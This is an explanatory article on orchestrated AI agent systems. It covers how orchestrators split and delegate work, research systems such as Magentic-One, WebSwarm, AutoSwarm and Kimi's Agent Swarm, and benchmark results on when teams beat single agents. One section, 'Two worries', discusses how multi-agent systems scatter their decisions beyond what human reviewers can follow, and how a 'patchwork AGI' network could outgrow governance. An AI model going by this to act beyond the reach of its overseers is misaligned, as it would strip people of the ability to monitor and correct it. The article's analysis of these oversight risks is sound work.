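# Orchestrated AI agents: how they divide work, why they are hard to monitor, and whether their capabilities could outrun governance

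## What is a master orchestrator?

A master orchestrator is an AI agent that takes a goal, divides it into tasks, gives the tasks to other agents and combines their results. It works roughly like a project manager, but it and the agents it manages are all software, most of it running on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies already sell products that work this way, for programming and other uses. These systems also interest people who work on AI safety and regulation, because agents and tools from many separate makers might be more capable together than any one of them is alone. AI capability could then grow without anyone training a stronger model, and rules designed to detect stronger models could fail to catch that growth. It is still unclear whether this is happening, and how fast.

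The word "master" is optional, since "orchestrator" alone covers agents that papers call by different names. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) has a "master agent" that breaks up a complex task and delegates the pieces, and *AOrchestra* (2026) has a "main agent".

### From base model to orchestrator

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes four agents that produce a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, delegates data gathering to agent B, which searches for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code on those figures to analyse trends, and agent A then writes the summary.

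Agent B is built around a base model, which is the trained model without any software or tools around it. A base model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a web page. It can write a search request, but the request has no effect unless there is a search function and software, called the harness, to pass the request to it. The search function is a tool, which is any external function that an agent can call. D's code execution is also a tool.

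The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, a survey of AI agents in 2026, describes how a harness works. The harness assembles a prompt from system rules, the user's instructions and the history so far, and sends it to the base model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call. If the reply is a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. The harness also enforces permissions that determine which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access and when a person has to approve a step.

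An agent is the whole assembly, a language model run in a loop in which it plans, acts through tools and observes the result. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use the same three steps and do not count a system without the loop as an agent. (They give the software that supplies tools and memory a separate name, scaffold. The Decoder folds it into the harness, which is simpler.)

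An orchestrator is an agent that can call other agents much as it calls a tool. In *AOrchestra*, it can act on its environment directly, delegate a subtask, or finish. A worker, or subagent, is an agent that carries out a task an orchestrator assigned. *AOrchestra* defines each worker by its instruction, context, set of tools and base model. So B, C and D could all run on the same base model and differ only in what A tells them and which tools they have. Designs vary in whether the orchestrator does any of the work itself. In some company systems, the orchestrator is closer to a layer of software than to a single agent. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a layer for financial underwriting, where a planning unit assigns data extraction and credit scoring to workers and a policy unit sets their constraints.

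Tomašev and colleagues conclude from their example that the four agents together have a capability, financial analysis, that none of them has alone. This is true in their setup, but mostly because they split up the tools, giving search to agent B and code execution to agent D. A single agent with both tools and a document parser could attempt the whole report. The Decoder describes OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, doing something close to this with an image. It searched the web, wrote code to zoom in, searched again and answered, all without a second agent. The example therefore illustrates how agents can divide work, but it is weak evidence that the task requires more than one agent.

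### What an orchestrator is not

Programmers were chaining language models together before any model chose the order of the steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, distinguishes workflows from agents by what controls the process. In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the path, while in an agent the model directs its own steps. As a workflow, the financial report would always run search, extraction and analysis in that order. If the filings mentioned a subsidiary with separate accounts, a workflow with no step for this would carry on with incomplete figures, whereas an orchestrator could send B back for the missing accounts. This flexibility makes agents less predictable, which is why Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks.

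Sources use these terms inconsistently. Anthropic itself lists "orchestrator-workers" among its workflows, even though the central model works out the subtasks from the input. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* uses "sequential orchestration" for a fixed pipeline that has no orchestrator. It is more useful to check whether a model decides on the subtasks while the job is running than to rely on the label.

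A model router only classifies a request and sends the whole of it to a suitable model or agent. Anthropic's example is a system that sends easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a more capable model. A router that received the request for a financial report would pick one agent to do the whole job, so it would have no results to combine afterwards. Reid and colleagues found routers of this kind in customer service, where there is a single hand-off and often only one agent is active at a time.

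In a flat team, nobody assigns the work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, built teams with no roles or manager. Each agent has its own context and sealed-off workspace, and all of them can read and post notes on a shared forum at any time. Four agents writing the financial report this way would each receive the full assignment. If one posted that it had found the filings, another might use them to start on the figures, but no agent would be told to do so.

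A market of agents coordinates through prices. Tomašev and colleagues compare it to people trading in financial markets, where each participant acts on its own incentives and information, and prices combine these into an outcome no participant planned. Markets and orchestrators can coexist. If A needs figures from a filing and three extraction agents offer to supply them, competition determines which agent gets the job, but A still created the job and will put the result into its summary.

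### Three meanings of "decentralised"

The word "decentralised" causes much confusion in this area because people use it for three separate properties of a system of agents: no single agent assigns the work, many parties own and run the agents, and many parties build the parts.

Suppose a bank runs agent A. Agent B belongs to a financial news service, C to a start-up that parses documents, and D to a cloud provider. D uses an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, inside an open-source harness, and hobbyists wrote the search tool that B calls. Every task comes from A, so the assignment of work is completely centralised. Ownership and construction are decentralised, because four organisations run the agents and most of the people who made the pieces have never dealt with the bank.

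By contrast, no agent assigns work in the flat teams of Wang and colleagues, but one research group ran every agent. The group got its base model from Alibaba's Qwen team and its harness, Codex, from OpenAI.

These differences affect how people can respond when a system misbehaves. If one agent assigns all the work, a log of its instructions records the plan, even when the workers' records are unavailable. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can switch them off. If many makers built the parts, perhaps none of them had the chance to test the combined system before someone assembled it.

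The bank's system needs a common way to connect agents and tools from different makers, and agent protocols provide one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. Agent B could use it to reach a search engine or a database of filings. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes Agent2Agent (A2A) as an open standard that lets agents discover each other, delegate tasks and exchange work, regardless of which company made them. Agent A could use it to find B and give it the job.

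### Governance tiers

In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort systems into three tiers by how much common authority the interacting agents are under.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose any rules it likes on them. ServiceNow's orchestrator agent, for example, coordinates specialised agents across a company's departments. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, which the participants negotiate or a mediating party sets. For example, retailers' automated pricing agents change prices many times a day in response to competitors in a marketplace that Amazon governs. In an open environment, no authority covers both sides of an interaction. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, lets people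 run agents that check in for flights and deal with customer-service systems across the web, and no register lists whom these agents may deal with.

The tier depends on the minimum governance common to all the agents in an interaction, so adding one outside agent can change it. If the bank owned all four agents, the financial report would fall under singular governance. If the bank had contracts with the news service and the other suppliers under a common set of rules, governance would be federated. If agent A picked an extraction agent from a public directory and knew nothing about its operator, that part of the work would be in the open tier. Companies can change tiers without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a customer-service system designed for human customers gains an agent its owner does not govern as soon as a customer sends an agent instead.

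The tiers are based on who runs the agents and reveal little about who built them. When a vendor supplies or hosts the model, Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the deploying organisation as jointly running one agent, and the system can still be under singular governance. A company can therefore have full authority over agents whose base models it did not train and cannot inspect.

### From research prototypes to products

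The basic design appeared in 2023. In HuggingGPT, from researchers at Zhejiang University and Microsoft, ChatGPT split a request into tasks, chose a specialised model for each from the Hugging Face library, ran the models and wrote up the results. Microsoft's AutoGen gave programmers a framework for building agents that converse with one another. Much of the work over the next two years went into making single agents reliable enough to be worth combining. The Decoder argues that the important change of 2025 was in the models themselves, which developers had by then trained to plan and use tools. Anthropic released MCP, a connecting standard, in late 2024, and Google launched another, A2A, in April 2025 and soon moved it to the Linux Foundation. By 2026 companies were selling agent teams. IBM describes Perplexity Computer, which breaks a job into pieces and has specialised agents work on them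 simultaneously, and commercial coding tools now start their own workers to handle subtasks in parallel. In August 2026 A2A joined MCP under the Agentic AI Foundation. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the move could make it easier for companies to mix models and suppliers. The foundation counts more than 150 organisations behind A2A, but when Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare outside programming.

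### Two worries

One worry is that people will be unable to follow what these systems do. Reid and colleagues point out that even inside a single organisation, the reasoning and decisions behind a result are scattered across many agents, with no single record of the whole, and that agents act faster than human reviewers can read. If agent C misreads a revenue figure, D computes a trend from the wrong figure and A writes that trend into the summary, perhaps without either of them having opened the filing. The systems are harder to follow when the agents belong to many owners, and Tomašev and colleagues think centralised oversight of large systems may not be possible.

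The other worry is that the network of agents could become complex faster than anyone builds safety measures for it. Tomašev and colleagues argue that this could happen if common standards bring the cost of connecting agents close to zero. The network might even amount to what they call patchwork AGI, general intelligence that belongs to the network and to no single agent in it. If deploying agents stays expensive, they say, the network will stay sparse and the risk will recede. Deliberate coordination was rare in mid-2026, which suggests that the network was still fairly sparse then. Reid and colleagues also credit much of the recent improvement in agents to training inside the organisations that make the base models. To the extent that they are right, capability still grows mainly in a few companies that regulators can identify and question. The worry about speed is strongest if capability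 no longer grows mainly in those companies.

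## How does an orchestrator divide and dispatch work?

An orchestrator works in a cycle. It interprets the goal, splits it into tasks, hands out the tasks that are ready, checks the results and revises the plan if something has gone wrong. In pseudocode:

```
goal = interpret(request)
tasks = split(goal)            # each task lists the tasks it depends on
while goal is not met and budget remains:
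    ready = open tasks whose dependencies all have accepted results
    for each task in ready, in parallel:
        worker = choose a base model and tools for the task
        result = worker.run(write_brief(task))
        if the result passes a check: accept it
        else: reopen the task with corrections
    if progress has stalled or the results change the picture:
        tasks = replan(goal, accepted results)
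return combine(accepted results)
```

For the financial report, agent A would first settle which company and which years the user means. It would then record that C cannot extract figures until B has found the filings, and that D cannot analyse trends until C has the figures. The search for market news does not depend on any other task, so it can run alongside the extraction. If a filing were missing, A would re-plan, perhaps by sending B to the company's own website.

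An orchestrator can run this cycle with only two tools. The top orchestrator in *WebSwarm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for web research, has one tool for sending a written task to a worker and another for submitting the final answer. It must call exactly one of them per turn and cannot search the web itself.

### What a good brief contains

A worker usually has only the information in its brief. Song and colleagues instruct their orchestrator to put every date, exclusion and formatting requirement into the brief, because the worker can't see the user's message or the orchestrator's earlier reasoning.

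Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the same lesson from Research, a commercial feature in which a lead Claude agent sends out other Claude agents to search. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. A brief for agent C might ask for revenue and net income from five annual filings (the objective), in a table in millions of dollars with a page number for each figure (the format). It would also specify the document parser rather than the web (the tools) and exclude quarterly figures and trends (the boundaries).

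At first Anthropic let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". That instruction did not specify a period or industry, so each worker had to guess. One looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

The lead agent was also bad at judging how many workers a question needed. Early versions started 50 workers for simple queries. Anthropic then added rules to the prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten workers for complex research.

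When Research runs, the lead agent saves its plan outside its context, so the plan survives if the context grows too long and the harness truncates it. The lead agent typically starts three to five workers at once, waits for all of them to finish, reads their findings and decides whether to start more. A final agent matches the claims in the answer to sources. Waiting for the whole group keeps coordination simple, but one slow search can hold up everything, and the lead agent cannot correct a worker that has misunderstood its brief until that worker finishes.

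Anthropic's results from June 2025 are still among the most quoted, although the models are now old. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. It also used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. From these figures, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) calculates that the multi-agent system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent.

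That makes the 90.2% hard to interpret. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The company says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. Some of the gain may therefore have come from more searching. Finding out how much requires tests at equal cost, which the next section covers. The base model also mattered, since upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

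### Magentic-One: one orchestrator with a written record

Research keeps its plan in a saved note. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, made the written record the centre of the design. Their Microsoft system has one orchestrator and a fixed set of workers that browse the web, read files and write code. (They also count as an agent the terminal that runs the code, but it contains no language model, so it is really a tool.)

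The orchestrator keeps two documents. The first, the task ledger, lists the facts it already has, the facts it needs to look up, the facts it can derive and its educated guesses, followed by a plan. The second, the progress ledger, holds its answers to five questions, which it asks itself before every action:

- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
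- What should that agent do?

Whenever the team is looping or stuck, the orchestrator adds one to a counter. If the counter goes above two, the orchestrator stops handing out work, reflects on what went wrong, rewrites the task ledger and the plan, and clears the workers' contexts so that they start again from the new plan. This limit gives the workers some room to recover from small errors by themselves, without letting them repeat a failed search indefinitely.

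*Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) explains that the orchestrator in *Magentic-One* calls its workers one at a time. This design offers specialisation and recovery from errors, but it does not save time by running workers in parallel.

To test the ledgers, Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent should act next. Performance on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, files and code, fell by 31%. The simpler version also lacked the plan, the loop detection and the explicit instructions, so the experiment is evidence that active direction helps, but it doesn't show which part matters. Removing any one worker lowered performance by 21% to 39%, but each worker has its own tools, so these drops largely reflect the loss of the tools. The full system answered 38% of the GAIA test questions correctly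 in 2024, compared with 92% for humans.

### WebSwarm: workers that delegate in turn

In *WebSwarm*, a worker can become an orchestrator. One user asked for a table of the standard products of six spirits brands, with bottle sizes and alcohol content. The system split the job by brand. The worker for each brand first had other workers find the list of products, then sent out more workers to fill in the details of each one, so the top orchestrator didn't need the number of products.

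Every task comes with one of four modes, which determine how the worker goes about it:

- *Atom*: the worker looks up a narrow fact itself.
- *Deep*: searchers propose candidates for an unknown answer, and a separate verifier checks each one against the clues.
- *Wide*: the worker gives similar items to parallel workers and merges what they return.
- *Entity collect*: several workers list the members of a set from different sources, and the parent removes duplicates and doubtful entries.

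Before splitting a wide task, *WebSwarm* sends a scout to see how the web organises the information. For a list of every Taylor Swift tour concert since 2010, the scout found that the pages were organised by tour rather than by year, so the system assigned one tour to each of six workers. Song and colleagues found that removing the scout barely changed accuracy on WideSearch, a test that requires large tables as answers, but raised the average number of web tool calls from 137 to 240.

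Recursion improved the answers. On 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents in place of the live web, *WebSwarm* scored 68.0% with the base model GLM-4.5. It scored 63.5% when only the top orchestrator could delegate, and a single agent on the same base model scored 50.5%. But a single agent on a different base model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 66.5%, so changing the model raised the score nearly as much as adding the structure. On WideSearch, *WebSwarm* filled in more table cells correctly than the single agent did, but it got only 7% of the tables entirely right, compared with 4% for the single agent.

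### AutoSwarm: results that need acceptance

Workers that are free to delegate may still produce results that do not fit together. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) focuses on this problem. The system plans a team before work starts and must justify each role by what the team would lose if that role were removed or merged with another. It then divides the work into task units, each with a responsible agent, a supervising agent, an expected result and written conditions for accepting it.

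A unit of work that depends on another cannot start until the supervisor has accepted the earlier unit's result. If the supervisor rejects that result, the earlier unit goes back to the responsible agent with corrections. A failed unit blocks everything that depends on it until the supervisor arranges a replacement or changes the dependency. All of this goes into a shared record, which determines who acts next.

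Suppose agent C finds that a filing mentions a subsidiary with separate accounts. In *Magentic-One*, C would report this and the central orchestrator would choose the next step. In *WebSwarm*, if C were working in wide mode, it could send its own worker to find the accounts. In *AutoSwarm*, if the conditions for the extraction required the subsidiary's figures, the extraction would not be accepted until it included them, so D could not start calculating trends from incomplete data.

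Li and colleagues tested *AutoSwarm* on LongCLI-Bench, a set of 20 long programming tasks, with three base models. Its pass rates were 10, 12.5 and 15 percentage points higher than a single agent's, an average gain of 12.5 points. They ran every configuration twice, so the average gain amounts to five more successes in 40 attempts. *AutoSwarm* did better in both runs with every model, which is encouraging, but the test was small.

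Their results on Plancraft, a set of 117 crafting puzzles from Minecraft, suggest that not every orchestrator helps. Using the same base model, *AutoSwarm* solved 74.4% of the puzzles, a single agent solved 60.7%, and a plain orchestrator with three workers solved only 48.7%. Each configuration had one run, so small differences should not count for much, but the plain orchestrator solved 14 fewer puzzles than the single agent.

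### Training an orchestrator

All the orchestrators so far follow instructions that people wrote. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that this would fade, as companies trained models to decide for themselves how many workers to start and how to divide a task. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the company Moonshot, describes a system of this kind, called Agent Swarm. According to Kimi, the swarm can have up to 100 workers and take up to 1,500 coordinated steps, with no predefined roles. (Kimi has since announced a larger model, K3.)

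Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that scored well. It trained only the orchestrator and left the workers unchanged. Training both would have made it difficult to tell which deserved credit for a result. The final answer is an unreliable measure of each worker's performance, because it can be correct despite a worker's mistake or wrong even when some workers did their part correctly.

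The score had three parts:

reward = a × (starting workers) + b × (workers finishing their subtasks) + (quality of the final result)

The first part addresses what *Kimi K2.5* calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself and never finds out whether delegation would help. Rewarding it for starting workers creates a different problem, spurious parallelism, where it starts many workers without dividing the task usefully. The second part discourages this by rewarding finished subtasks. Moonshot reduced a and b to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result counted.

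It also limited the time the system could take, measured in critical steps:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest worker)

Under this measure, an extra worker helps only if it shortens the longest job in its stage, for example by taking over half of a large search. Adding a tenth small search beside a large one would not shorten the stage. The training tasks were too broad or too long for a single agent to finish comfortably within its budget, but the prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel.

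On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 78.4%, against 60.6% for the same model as a single agent. The single agent reached 74.9% when its harness discarded old history to free up context, which cut the swarm's lead from almost 18 points to 3.5. Much of the swarm's advantage on this test therefore probably came from giving each worker a fresh context. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster, and this gain is more clearly a result of parallel work. These are Moonshot's own measurements. They compare a trained swarm with one agent, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from having workers.

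Hand-written orchestration has not disappeared, either. *WebSwarm* relies on prompts and involves no training of the models for teamwork.

### A worked example with ten subtasks

Suppose a bank asks agent A to compare three companies, X, Y and Z. Agent A divides the job into ten subtasks and sends them out in five stages. The step counts are invented, but the time calculation uses Moonshot's formula.

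| Stage | Subtasks, with steps for each | Total steps | Slowest worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the filings of X (8), Y (8) and Z (12); find market news (15) | 43 | 15 |
| 2 | Extract the figures for X (10), Y (10) and Z (10) | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | Calculate trends (12) | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | Use the news to explain the trends (10) | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | Write the summary (5) | 5 | 5 |
| All | Ten subtasks | 100 | 52 |

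A single agent would take 100 steps. The team takes 52, plus one step for A to dispatch each of the five stages, for a total of 57. If all steps take equally long, the team finishes about 1.75 times faster. Ten workers would be no faster than four, because at most four subtasks are ready at once. Starting each extraction as soon as its filing arrives, without waiting for the news search, would reduce the total to 54. The last three subtasks would still have to run one after another.

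But the team uses more tokens than the single agent. At 2,000 tokens a step, the single agent uses 200,000 tokens over 100 steps. The team takes the same 100 steps, but it also has to write and read briefs and results. If this adds 4,000 tokens per subtask, the team's total is 240,000. At the ratio of 3.75 that Epoch AI derived from Anthropic's figures, it would be 750,000. The higher figure is more realistic for open-ended research, where workers also search more than a single agent would. Some of that extra searching may improve the answer.

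Suppose the worker on company Y misreads a revenue figure in thousands as millions, and A accepts the result. The report is then wrong, even though the other nine workers did what their briefs asked. A single agent could make the same mistake, but it would probably still have the filing in its context when it calculated the trends.

The delay depends on when someone notices the error. If A catches it straight away, repeating the extraction takes 10 steps and another dispatch, and the job finishes in 68 steps. If the bank catches it in the finished report, the team has to redo the extraction and the three subtasks after it. This adds 41 steps, including dispatches, which brings the total to 98 and cancels almost all the time saved by working in parallel.

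Errors also add up across workers. If each of the ten results is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are correct only about 60% of the time. If the orchestrator catches and corrects four out of five errors, all ten are correct about 90% of the time.

### How delegation fails

The failures can be grouped by the steps of the cycle. Some happen when the orchestrator splits the task, as when it starts 50 workers for a simple question. Others come from the brief, as with the two workers who did the same research on chips. Still others come from failing to re-plan or from accepting an unchecked result.

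Fourney and colleagues ranked the failures of *Magentic-One* by frequency. They had GPT-4o write a post-mortem of each run, label the causes and merge similar labels. The most common failure was repeating unproductive actions, such as the same failed web search, without changing approach. The second was marking tasks as complete without enough verification. The third, getting lost in website menus and tabs, has little to do with delegation. The two leading problems are therefore failures of re-planning and checking, even though the system has a counter designed to detect loops. A language model did the labelling, and the ranking covers one system from 2024, so other designs may well fail in different proportions.

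In *AutoSwarm*, Li and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) for two weaknesses, misaligned responsibilities and handoffs without enough verification. Their own experiment on Plancraft suggests how much each weakness hurts performance. The full system solved 87 of the 117 puzzles. When they replaced the detailed requirements for each result with ordinary descriptions of the goal, it solved 82, five fewer. When they kept the requirements but let supervisors use results without reviewing them, it solved 72, 15 fewer. They ran each version only once, so the smaller difference could be chance.

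How well a reviewer can catch errors depends on the evidence available. In one of the programming tasks, an *AutoSwarm* worker made the same error as the single agent it was competing with. The team recovered because tests on the code exposed the error, and the supervising agent then confirmed the repair. Code is unusual in that a program can often check it. To check the misread revenue figure, A or another worker would have to reopen the filing, which takes extra steps and tokens for every figure in the report.

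## When do many agents achieve more than one?

A group of agents can improve on a single agent by making more attempts, finishing sooner, or reaching a result that a single agent would not reach however long it ran. Comparisons often mix up these advantages because a group that scores higher has usually also used more compute.

The fair baseline for a team of N agents is best-of-N, the best result of N agents working separately. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) point out in *s³*, a paper on training agents to organise themselves, that a team can look better simply because it runs more agents, even if they never help each other.

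### More attempts

Suppose one agent solves a task with probability p and separate attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of N agents solves it is

success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of N agents independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1, ten agents all fail about 35% of the time, so best-of-N succeeds about 65% of the time. Reaching 90% takes 22 agents, because each additional agent raises the chance of success by less than the one before.

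This gain depends on being able to tell which attempt succeeded. Tests can do that for a program, but a bank that received ten versions of its financial report would have to check them all. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but agents that run on the same base model may fail on the same tasks. Suppose an agent solves half of a set of tasks 20% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is still 10%, but ten agents would solve only about 45% of the tasks, and adding more agents could not raise that above 50%.

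### More speed

The usual formula for how much faster N agents finish is

speed-up = N^λ

where λ is the parallelisation exponent. At λ = 1, a hundred agents finish in a hundredth of the time. At λ = 0, they are no faster than one. At λ = 0.6, they finish about 16 times faster, but a hundred agents working for a sixteenth of the time do about 6 times as much work in total. In general, total work grows as N^(1 − λ).

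Economists use λ, which they call the "stepping on toes" parameter, to describe human teams. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, close to economists' estimates for people. With a λ of 0.5, a hundred agents would be 10 times faster than one but do 10 times as much work in total, and with a λ of 0.7, they would be about 25 times faster and do about 4 times as much work. Better training for teamwork could raise λ.

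Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, report a smaller speed-up. They divided a set of robots among agents, which planned the robots' routes in parallel while a coordinator tested each proposed change. Six agents finished the search about twice as fast as one in the median case (a λ of about 0.39), but spent more in total.

The bank's comparison of three companies in the previous section gives almost the same figure. Four workers were 1.75 times as fast as one, so λ is about 0.40. But ten workers would have been no faster than four, which lowers λ to 0.24. This means λ depends on the task and the size of the team, not only on the model.

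Whether many agents achieve more than one also depends on how much the parts of a task affect each other. In Ilin and Richtárik's experiments, a team of three agents found collision-free routes in every run when each agent received information about conflicts with the others' robots. Without that information, the same team rarely avoided collisions. Some problems are even harder to divide. If two parts of a program share an interface that can change only when both parts change together, two agents that each edit one part at a time will get stuck.

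### Why coordination can get worse as a team grows

Best-of-N needs only one agent to succeed, while other jobs need something from every agent. Jha and colleagues consider a team in which each agent holds one piece of information and somebody has to collect all of them. A transfer fails if the sender doesn't send the piece, or the recipient doesn't read it or records it wrongly. If each transfer succeeds independently with probability q, a given agent ends up with everything with probability

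q^(N − 1)

At q = 0.7, a particular agent has a 34% chance of collecting everything in a team of four and a 0.5% chance in a team of sixteen. The chance that at least one agent does so is somewhat higher, because any member could collect everything, but for sixteen agents it is still at most about 8%. To give a particular agent in a team of sixteen a 90% chance, q would have to be about 0.993.

Retrying each failed transfer once raises the chance that a transfer succeeds from 70% to 91%, and the chance that a given agent in a group of sixteen has everything from 0.5% to 24%. But the system has to detect the failure first. An orchestrator can do this fairly easily by checking which expected results are missing. Broadcasting everything to everyone takes up a lot of context. If each agent sends one message to all the others, four agents receive 12 messages in total and sixteen receive 240.

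### Teams on a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google, reports the broadest set of experiments. It compared a single agent with four team designs: agents that never communicate, workers under an orchestrator, a flat team that debates in rounds, and a mixture of orchestration and direct messages. The paper's first version covered 180 configurations, testing nine base models in all five designs on four benchmarks. Every design had the same tools and the same total step limit, so an agent in a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

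The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, the single agent scored 34.9% on average and the orchestrated team scored 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's summary of the work, explains that separate agents could look at revenue, costs and market comparisons at the same time. On the Minecraft crafting puzzles of Plancraft, the single agent scored 56.8%, the orchestrated team 28.2%, and the agents that never communicated 17.0%. On web research and common office tasks, the best team was only about three points ahead of the single agent.

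Records of the runs show what went wrong for the orchestrated team on Plancraft. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. The team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents. Looking up the recipe takes a moment and every agent can see the inventory, so the team used part of its budget on messages about two jobs that needed almost no work.

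This is stronger evidence against these four designs on Plancraft than against teams on sequential tasks in general. In the tests described earlier, Li and colleagues' *AutoSwarm* beat a single agent on the same benchmark, although their plain orchestrator did worse than the single agent.

Kim and colleagues later added two benchmarks for programming and terminal work, bringing the total to 260 configurations. On the programming tasks, all the teams did 2% to 15% worse than the single agent. On the terminal tasks, the agents that never communicated did 2% better than the single agent, and the orchestrated team did 19% worse. Each configuration attempted only 20 of these tasks, so the smaller differences mean little.

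They conclude that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent scores above about 45%. I would not use that as a cut-off.

The flat team improved on the single agent in the office tasks, where the single agent already scored 63%. The study's statistical model picks the best design for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, but it explains only about 37% of the variation in scores.

Kim and Liu write that agents working without communication amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. In the paper, both figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, though the widely repeated 17.2 is easy to misread as an increase in failed tasks. The rate of failed tasks rose much less, to roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate.

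A smaller study, *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, September 2026), compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. Every role used the same small model, with 7 billion parameters and no further training. An automatic process improved the prompts by trial and error, with the same limit on total model calls for the team as for the single agent.

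On 134 household tasks in a text-based environment, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks. On 80 online shopping tasks, the team did worse. Neither difference was statistically significant. The process had left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, so all the improvement came from the executor.

The "equal inference cost" in the paper's title applies only to the search for better prompts. In the final test on household tasks, the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task as the single agent, which makes its result look worse. But 134 tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Based on how often the two disagreed, the team's true score could be anywhere from about 4 points lower than the single agent's to about 7 points higher. A small model may also be unable to play three usefully different roles.

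### Teams that can spend more

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) left budgets unequal to see what a team could achieve with the extra money. Their October study from the company Cohere, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, required agents to recreate 200 programs, ranging from small utilities to the video tool FFmpeg, using only a runnable copy of each program and its documentation. A lead agent could delegate planning, writing code, testing, or all three.

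Teams in which every agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than a solo agent, but they cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. When the lead waited for each worker to finish, the workers' time added to its own. Letting the lead keep working saved time, but with minimal instructions it also lowered the score by about 6 points, because the lead often acted on partial results or finished before its workers did.

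Samway and colleagues measure what the extra money buys as

efficiency = (team's score − solo score) / (team's cost − solo cost)

Delegating only the planning reached the same score as delegating all three stages at half the cost, and gained 3.8 points per extra $100 compared with 1.4. The agents could not see the original code, so they had to find out what each program did by trying it. Several workers could try different features at once. Beyond four workers, extra coders mostly produced more files for the lead to fit together. On another benchmark, which supplied the layout of the code in advance, delegating the coding helped most.

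A Sol lead could also use a cheaper model, Luna, for its planning workers, which kept 47.5% of the gain for 13.9% of the extra cost. But when Luna workers wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone.

These comparisons give the solo agent one attempt. The money spent on the team would have paid for three to seven solo attempts, and the results don't show whether the best of those would have matched the team.

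### Results that separate agents did not reach

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, 17 September 2026) compared teams of agents with best-of-N. The teams were flat, and their agents shared notes, scores and failed approaches in a common folder. Each agent had to start with a different approach and was supposed to adopt another agent's only if it had clearly scored better. Every agent had the same budget, whether in a team or alone.

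One test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games that come without instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the base model, the results were:

| Agents | Games solved by separate agents (best-of-N) | Games solved by a team | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents. The extra tokens don't explain the gain, since it took 33 separate agents to match a team of five, and they used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team.

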